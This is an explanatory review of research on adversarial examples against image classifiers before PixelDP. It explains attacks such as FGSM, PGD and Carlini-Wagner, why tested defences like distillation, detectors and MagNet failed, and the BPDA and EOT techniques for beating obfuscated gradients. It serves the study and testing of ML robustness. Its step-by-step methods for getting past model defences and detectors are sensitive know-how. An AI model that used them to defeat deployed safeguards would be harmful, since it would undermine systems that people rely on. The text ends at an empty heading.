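# Defences against adversarial examples before PixelDP: why untested claims of robustness failed and what the first certified methods proved

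## What a claim of robustness says, and two ways to support it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a trained model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then assigns a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2014. Most were best-effort defences, which their designers tested against particular attacks without proving anything about others, and stronger attacks broke most of them. A smaller group, certified defences, came with a proof covering every attack up to a stated size. For several years those proofs worked only for small networks or particular kinds of model.

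Two groups described the problem in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the image closest to an original that a network would give a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain this. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

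The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts. Neural networks seemed much more robust because the attack followed the gradient of the network's score (the direction in which the score changes fastest). Far from the decision boundary that gradient was nearly zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. Researchers later called this problem gradient masking, and it is a large part of why tested defences failed. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards legitimate files, many more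 attacks on the networks succeeded.

PixelDP marks the end of the period covered here. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented it as the first certified defence to scale to large networks and datasets. PixelDP adds random noise inside a network, and its guarantee comes from the theory of data privacy. The paper appeared online on 9 February 2018 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2019. "Before PixelDP" can mean before either date, so work from the fifteen months between them can count as earlier or later.

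### Robustness at an input

Calling a model robust means little unless we specify how to measure a change to the input and how large a change the attacker may make. The usual measures are norms of the perturbation, which is the list of changes to the individual input values. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which in the PDF task is the number of keywords the attacker adds. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

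L-infinity and L2 limits of the same size allow the attacker quite different changes. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets every pixel move by a tenth of its range at the same time. An L2 limit of 0.1 applies to the changes in all pixels jointly, so the attacker can move one pixel by 0.1 or all 784 pixels of a small image by about 0.0036 each.

The attack size, ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a chosen norm. The norm ball around an input is the set of all points within ε of it. A model is robust at an input if it gives every point in the ball the same label as the input. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and a model is robust at a correctly classified input exactly when the margin stays positive over the whole ball.

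A model can be robust at an input and still be wrong, because it may give the same incorrect label to the input and everything near it. Robust accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies both correctly and robustly. Lecuyer and colleagues note that the field has no settled definition of a plausible input, so researchers measure robustness on held-out examples, much as they measure ordinary accuracy.

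Norms are an imperfect measure of how different two images look to people. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes it for a viewer, but the rotated image is far from the original in any of these norms. Differing reporting conventions also make distances hard to compare. Szegedy and colleagues divided by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their distortion of 0.058 for one digit network corresponds to an ordinary L2 length of about 1.6.

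Four image datasets recur in the literature.

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Training images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 28×28 | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from Google Street View, colour, 32×32 | 3,072 | about 73,000 | about 26,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures of single objects, 32×32 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
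| ImageNet | Photographs, colour, 299×299 in PixelDP's tests | 268,203 | over 1 million | 50,000 | 1,000 |

MNIST is by far the easiest. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can in principle ignore large changes to them. A result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works on photographs.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume this attacker knows everything except the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs.

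Keeping the weights secret is weak protection. Biggio and colleagues gave an attacker 100 sample files and the target's labels for them. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on those, attacked the substitute, and evaded the real detector almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. One digit network misclassified 20.3% of the examples they had made for a larger network, while larger random noise caused it no errors.

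A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that holds in the white-box setting also holds in the black-box setting. Most of the claims at issue are white-box claims. The hardest test of such a claim is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works.

### A ceiling from attacks, a floor from proofs

Suppose an attacker searches the ball around a test image. If the search finds a point that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust there. If it finds nothing, there may be no such point, or the search may have been poor. A proof that the margin stays positive throughout the ball shows that the model is robust there, but a failed attempt at a proof may only mean that the bound was too loose. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks give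 an upper bound on robustness and proofs give a lower bound.

In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 images. It gets 50 wrong with no attacker present, and an attack flips another 250, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A proof covers 550 of the remaining 700 images, so certified accuracy is 55%. True robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%, because the other 150 images withstood this attack but are not covered by the proof. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound, without any change to the model.

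The same ordering applies to the margin for a single image. The proved lower bound is at most the true minimum margin over the ball, which is at most the margin at any point an attack finds in the ball.

In practice the gap can be wide. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with 4.2% test error and certified that no L-infinity attack of size 0.1 could push its error above 35%. Based on those two numbers alone, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95.8%, and only an attack can lower the upper figure.

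Athalye and colleagues point out that establishing a defence means ruling out every attack, whereas breaking it takes only one. Attack results are still useful, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. For an undefended network, that bound is usually close enough to zero to show that the network is not robust. Problems arise when accuracy under attack is high and readers mistake it for a lower bound.

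### The linear case, where the two bounds meet

For a linear classifier, there is no gap between the proven bound and the strongest attack. Let the margin be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Changing the pixels by δ changes the margin by the sum of each weight times its δ, and the attacker wants that sum to be as negative as possible. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Raghunathan and colleagues note that this bound is tight, since this perturbation attains it. The classifier is robust at a correctly classified input exactly when the original margin exceeds that amount.

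Under an L2 limit, the attacker does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the loss is ε times the L2 length of the weight vector. Under an L1 limit, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the pixel with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this with PDFs, where the attack on a linear detector added one keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next.

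With 784 weights, each of absolute size 0.01, the numbers come out like this:

- An L-infinity change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.01 = 0.784.
- An L2 change of 0.1 moves it by 0.1 × √784 × 0.01 = 0.028.
- An L1 change of 0.1 moves it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

An image with margin 0.5 is therefore safe from the L2 attacker, but the L-infinity attacker can make the classifier mislabel it, because the L-infinity perturbation has an L2 length of 2.8. Both attackers have "attack size 0.1". Robustness figures in different norms can be compared only after a conversion of this kind.

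If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.028, a twenty-eighth as much as when the changes are chosen deliberately.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general. In a linear model with n inputs and average absolute weight m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by as much as ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is tiny. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

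The explanation is still in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, examined the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. It found that an image and its adversarial version generally lie on different pieces, with more changes of piece along the adversarial direction than along a random one, and concluded that the linear account rests on a false assumption. Carlini and Wagner, however, had found that the score of the target class changes almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example. Both findings can be true, since a path may cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ. The attack derived from the linear account works whether or not the account is correct.

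### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, treats the network as if it were linear near the input. The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels (how fast the loss, a measure of the model's error, rises as each pixel changes), keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

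x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attack requires one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear model, it finds the exact worst case, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error of a classifier of 3s against 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On deeper networks it is an approximation, though often a good enough one. At the same ε, a more complex MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. But a gradient describes the network only close to x. If the loss surface bends sharply there, a full step of ε can reach a point the network classifies correctly, even though there are adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball.

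Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard L-infinity attack. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α along its sign.
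3. Project back into the ball, which for L-infinity means clipping any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. For images, also clip to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss levels off.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

Biggio and colleagues had used the same loop of step and projection in 2013, but without random starts. Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely find an example with a much higher loss. This is decent evidence, but they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist and that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the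 worst example.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. Instead of fixing ε and looking for the highest loss, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · f(x + δ)

where f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, cut off at zero. Once f reaches zero the image counts as class t, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. The scores are the network's raw outputs, before the final step that converts them to probabilities. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. Simply clipping the pixels inside the objective can leave the search on a flat spot where the derivative is zero. The weight λ comes from a binary search for the smallest value that still yields a misclassification.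 Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of that search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, when they compared objectives. To get accuracy under attack at a given ε, one counts the correctly classified images for which the attack found nothing within that distance.

That comparison is the best reason to be wary of ceilings. On an undefended MNIST network, with target classes picked at random, the attack succeeded on 100% of 1,000 instances. With f computed from the probabilities instead of the raw scores, and nothing else changed, it succeeded on 44%. Someone who had only the weaker version might have thought the network was quite robust, when it had almost no robustness.

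### A network small enough to check by hand

The same failure fits in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Using the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), define

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = c − h1 − h2

where c is a constant. The test input is (0, 0) and the attack size is 1 in the L-infinity norm, so the attacker may choose any point in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

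When c = 1.5, both hidden units are 0 at (0, 0), so the margin is 1.5 and the network is correct. At (1, 0) both hidden units are 1, so the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the network is wrong. The network is therefore not robust at (0, 0).

A gradient attack that starts from (0, 0) can miss this. Both hidden units receive exactly 0 there, and the ReLU function has no derivative at 0 because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Software still has to return a value, and *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) records that the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both return 0. The computed gradient of the margin is then (0, 0). The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of zero, so it returns the original input, and projected gradient descent without a random start never moves. If the libraries returned 1 instead, the computed gradient would be (−2, 0), and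 a single step would reach (1, 0).

(Exact zeros do turn up in real networks. In an MNIST experiment in the same paper, two training runs that differed only in this convention stayed identical until about the 65th iteration and then diverged abruptly.)

Starting the search from random points mostly fixes the attack. In the quarter of the square where x1 is below −|x2|, both hidden units are off, so the margin is flat and a search that starts there does not move. From almost anywhere else, small steps lead to the right-hand edge, where the margin is −0.5. One random start fails about a quarter of the time, and ten random starts all fail about once in a million.

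With c = 2.5, the margin at (1, 0) is 0.5, and the attacks find nothing from any starting point. But the attack that got stuck at (0, 0) also found nothing at c = 1.5, so failed attacks don't prove that a network is safe. Proving that requires an argument about every point in the square.

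## Defences tested against existing attacks, 2014 to 2017

For most defences from these years, the designers ran an attack, saw it fail, and concluded that the model had become robust. The same kind of evidence is misleading in the two-input network. Often the defence had only caused gradient masking, which means that the adversarial examples still existed but the gradients no longer led to them. The gradient may be too small for the computer to store, point in a direction that doesn't help the attack, or be exactly zero because the model rounds its input first.

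### Defensive distillation

The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to z_N and a temperature T, the probability of class i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_N / T)]

Networks normally use a temperature of T = 1. Higher temperatures bring the class probabilities closer together. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) found that at T = 40 the largest probability from a CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.11, barely above the 0.10 that each of the ten classes would get if all were equally likely.

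Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, up to 100 in their tests.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
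4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that probabilities carry more information than plain labels. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". They expected a network trained on such probabilities to fit the training images less tightly, and its output to change more smoothly around them.

Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation with one attack, the saliency-map attack, which uses gradients to pick a few influential pixels and changes them by a large amount. They took 100 test images from each dataset, targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and let the attack alter up to 112 input values. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. They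 acknowledged that other attacks might do better. They also argued that knowing about the distillation would not clearly help an attacker, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model.

On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distilled network's gradients had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues computed the gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision at around 10⁻³⁸, so many of them were numerically close to zero. They took this as a sign of smoothness rather than a warning.

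Carlini and Wagner worked out why distillation blocked attacks that follow the gradient of the probabilities. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. They measured the sum of the absolute scores for an image, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Going back to T = 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores. If two classes have scores 5 apart, the less likely class gets a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient of the probabilities is of similar size. If the scores are 500 apart, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient is then zero too, so the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image. If distillation only multiplied every score by 100, the largest score would still be the largest, and every adversarial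 example would still work.

Carlini and Wagner's attack used a loss function that compares raw scores instead of probabilities, so probabilities that round to zero don't affect it. It succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks, whether the change to the image was measured by the number of altered pixels, L2 distance or L-infinity distance. On MNIST, with target classes picked at random, it needed to alter 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 on an ordinary network. The saliency-map attack had mostly failed even when allowed to alter 112. Distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and nearly doubled it on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60. It therefore made attacks somewhat harder, but by much less than the original success rates suggested.

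Carlini and Wagner distinguished between the two explanations by varying the temperature, T. As T rose, the saliency-map attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the distance to the adversarial examples that the new attack found was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05). Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and passing them to the distilled one. They did not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after they had corrected for the temperature.

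### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a more direct defence in 2014. At each training step they computed fast gradient sign examples for the current network and gave them half the weight in the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

That test used the same attack as training. The same paper reported that examples made on a different, undefended network caused 19.6% error, slightly more than examples made from the defended network's own gradients. Since knowing the weights can't hurt an attacker, the attack using those gradients must have missed some adversarial examples it could have found.

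Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their network became robust to one-step attacks but not to attacks that take many small steps. They noticed that some of their networks did better on adversarial images than on clean ones. A one-step perturbation depends on the true label in a simple way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and avoided it by building the perturbation without the true label.

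Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained this more fully in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Single-step adversarial training lowers the loss at the point where the step lands. It can do this by making the model robust throughout the ball around the image, but it is easier to bend the loss surface near the image so that the step lands on a harmless point.

Suppose an image has one pixel, an attack can change it by at most 1, and the margin after a change of δ is 1 − 2δ. At δ = 1 the margin is −1, so the network is wrong. Training could raise the margin over the whole interval, or it could add a tiny ripple around δ = 0 that reverses the slope there. With the ripple, the fast gradient sign method would step the wrong way, to δ = −1, where the margin is 3. The training loss would fall, but the adversarial example at δ = 1 would remain. An attacker who first moved to δ = 0.5, past the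 ripple, could follow the slope there to the adversarial example.

Tramèr and colleagues found that real networks behaved this way. The networks' loss surfaces curved sharply near the data, so taking a small random step before the gradient step made the attack much stronger. Examples transferred from undefended networks also fooled them more often than direct one-step attacks did. Training on multi-step examples, as Mądry and colleagues did, makes this shortcut harder to learn.

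### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

By early 2017 many researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detection methods from seven recent papers, against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the bare classifier and is unaware of any detector.
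- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy and attacks that.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

A perfect-knowledge attacker can optimise against the detector as well as the classifier. For several methods, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score is the highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. Running their usual attack on this function, with an ordinary class as the target, produces an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

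The table shows their results. Distances are average L2 lengths, given first for the unprotected network and then for the defended one. A false alarm is a natural image that the detector rejects.

| What the method examines | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class inside the classifier | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.26 |
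| The image, with a second network | Detects 98% on MNIST | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers, with a second network | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Minor principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving those components alone |
| Only the main principal components, as classifier input | No separate result | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
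| Principal components of the inner layers | Detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No need for a stronger attack |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Misses sets of 100 adversarial images | No need for a stronger attack |
| How typical the last hidden layer's values are | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random (dropout) | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
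| A blurred copy of the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | Succeeds with no increase |

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. The designers had mostly tested against the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack. The detector on the inner layers caught 99% of examples from those two attacks, but Carlini and Wagner could get it to catch at most 81% of examples from their own attack, the figure given in the table.

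Two of the failures show how a detector can respond to something other than whether an image is adversarial. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much each pattern varies across the data. One detector relied on the unusual weight that adversarial MNIST digits put on the last patterns. Those patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits, and the attack had happened to brighten them. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference vanished there. The method based on the last hidden layer flags an image whose values in that layer look unlike those of its class. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

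Dropout was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner described as "not completely broken". Their first perfect-knowledge attack on it used the merged function and failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced this to badly scaled gradients in their own loss function. They then sampled many versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would give the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An attack designed with full knowledge of a defence can therefore still be weak, and make the defence look stronger than it is.

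### MagNet, and defences in combination

*MagNet* (2017) made a more careful claim. Its designers accepted that an attacker with full access would be hard to stop, and claimed robustness in the grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier and knows that MagNet protects it but doesn't have MagNet's parameters. The defence uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce typical inputs. If an autoencoder reproduces an image badly, MagNet rejects the image. Otherwise it passes the reproduction, which should be free of small perturbations, to the classifier. MagNet picks at random from several autoencoders so that an attacker can't tailor an image to one of them. In the designers' tests, MagNet stopped the strongest attacks then known.

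The MagNet team had described its attacker honestly but had not tested what that attacker could do. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, stayed within those rules. They trained their own 32 autoencoders and looked for images that got past all of them. These images also fooled the defender's 16 autoencoders, which Carlini and Wagner had not used to make them, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

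The same paper broke two other defences by running the standard attack on the whole defended system. One of them, APE-GAN, used a network to clean each image before classification. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away, so the attack had made the cleaning network add to the distortion it was meant to remove.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether three combinations of weak defences made strong ones. The first, feature squeezing, classifies three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colour levels, and one that has been smoothed. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an even mix of natural images and adversarial ones made with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack.

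Reducing the colour levels is a rounding operation, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. He and colleagues therefore ran their search on the network without the rounding step and checked at each iteration whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They beat the full detector on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the original and adversarial images rose from 0.214 for an unprotected classifier to 0.601, and the detector rated the adversarial images less suspicious than the originals. On MNIST, the distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76. He and colleagues call that "still very small", but Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes of about 3.8 on the same digits.

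The second combination had one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The attack made every relevant classifier output the same wrong digit, but the adversarial images were about 81% farther from the originals than those that fooled a single classifier. The third combined three of the ten detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study and rejected an image if any of them flagged it as adversarial. On CIFAR-10, this raised the distance from 0.11 to 0.18.

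He and colleagues suggested that combinations fail because an example that fools one detector tends to fool the others. In their own tests, examples built against either of the two detectors that use a second network fooled the one based on the last hidden layer more than 90% of the time, but examples built against that detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. The direct attacks on the combined systems are therefore better evidence that combinations fail than this explanation is. *ATHENA* (2020) later argued that two or three defences are too few, and that the members of a larger, more varied collection can make up for one another's weaknesses. That remains possible, but the general classifier and its specialists already made 21 networks, and the attacker optimised against all of the relevant ones.

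### The moving camera

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that natural changes in viewpoint might protect object detectors without any added defence. They photographed printed adversarial images from various distances and angles, and a trained network classified most of the photographs correctly. A car's camera would capture a stop sign from many distances as the car approached, they reasoned, so the system would at worst misread the sign briefly. They asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if nobody could, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical effect.

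The attacks they tested were not designed to work across changes in viewpoint. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose by optimising over many simulated viewpoints at once. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

That refuted the general claim but left open whether self-driving cars were at risk. Cars use object detectors, which have to locate an object as well as name it, and the turtle had fooled only a classifier. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled two standard detectors across video sequences and with physical objects. Lu had also been lead author of the paper that made the original claim. The patterns needed large, visible changes, so camera movement does make the attack harder. *Weighted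 Average Precision* (2020) similarly concluded that software that tracks objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made examples. In a review of the following decade of work, Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still describe adversarial examples as a huge risk to automated driving.

### What a failed attack is worth

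The designers of these defences tested them against known attacks, and then they or their readers drew conclusions about attacks in general. A weak attack can make even an undefended network look robust, as happened on MNIST because of the choice of loss function. With randomly chosen target classes, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 42% of images from MNIST, 51% from CIFAR-10 and 2% from ImageNet, while Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack succeeded on all of them.

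The best argument for these defences is that security is rarely absolute. A defence that only makes attacks take longer is still useful, and many attackers won't know which defence they face. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that changing many features is easy in an image but may be hard in a spam email that still has to make sense. In such a setting, a defence that forces attackers to make larger changes could be very useful.

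For images, the defences usually made attacks only slightly harder. MagNet and the two defences that Carlini and Wagner broke alongside it each increased the distance between an image and its adversarial version by roughly 30%. Dropout increased it about fivefold on CIFAR-10, but the original distance was so small that people still could not see the change. None of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper took more than a few minutes per image. Designing a new loss function takes skill, but only one person has to do it, and Carlini and Wagner published their code.

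Some detectors worked well against attackers who did not know about them. Dropout caught 95% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and two of the detectors caught about 98% on MNIST. This helps against someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it, but false alarms can outweigh the benefit. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 81% of those while rejecting 28% of natural images, as the detector on the inner layers did. Out of a million images, it correctly flags 810 and wrongly flags about 280,000, so roughly one alarm in 350 is genuine.

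An attacker who does not know about a defence may also get past it by luck. MagNet had done well against attackers who worked only from the undefended classifier, including those using Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) kept the same setting, changing only the attack's distance measure from L2 to L1. The resulting examples easily bypassed MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

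## Defences tested by attacks designed to break them

Hardly any of the defences published up to 2017 came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Claims tested this way mostly held up no better than untested ones, and Athalye and colleagues worked out much of the reason in 2018.

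### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues selected every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This left nine papers, after they excluded two that offered proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. One of the nine was a borderline case, because its designers had proposed a statistic for telling adversarial images from natural ones and said they did not intend it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues included it because the designers argued that the statistic was hard to evade.

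Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, with the same norm and the same attack size. An attacker who may make larger changes can fool almost any classifier, so success outside those limits would not have refuted the paper's claim. When a paper used both MNIST and a harder dataset, they tested only on the harder one. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images and counted an attack as successful only if it produced a randomly chosen wrong label, because confusing similar classes, such as German shepherd and Dobermann, is a minor error.

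Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

Obfuscated gradients are a special case of gradient masking in which the design of the defence causes the masking, usually unintentionally. Other masking is learned during training, as it was in networks trained on one-step examples. The study found three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients, and an attacker needs a different technique for each.

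### Shattered gradients

A defence shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or wrong. Rounding the pixels does this, and so can unstable arithmetic.

Suppose the defence passes an image x through a cleaning step g and gives the result to an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole model is f(g(x)). If g rounds, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the derivative of the whole model. But a cleaning step should leave an image roughly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that the derivative of g is 1:

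∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which calculates the output, and a backward pass, which calculates the derivatives. The attacker keeps the layer that has no useful gradient on the forward pass, but replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass.

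In an invented example, a model takes one pixel as input, the defence rounds it to the nearest quarter, and the margin is 0.6 minus the rounded value. A pixel of 0.3 rounds to 0.25, which gives a margin of 0.35. The true gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged. With BPDA the slope is −1, so the attacker raises the pixel in steps of 0.1. At 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 the pixel rounds to 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. At 0.7 it rounds to 0.75, the margin falls to −0.15, and the model misclassifies the input.

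Each step uses a slightly incorrect gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. But the forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack had no effect on one of the defences and was many times weaker on another.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time they classify something. An attacker who computes a gradient from one random draw will probably never face that same model again.

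The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. If t is a random transformation, the attacker optimises the average output over all the transformations the defence might choose. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k draws gives an estimate:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))]

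For example, suppose the true gradient for some pixel is 0.1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, and averaging 100 draws raises that to 84%.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

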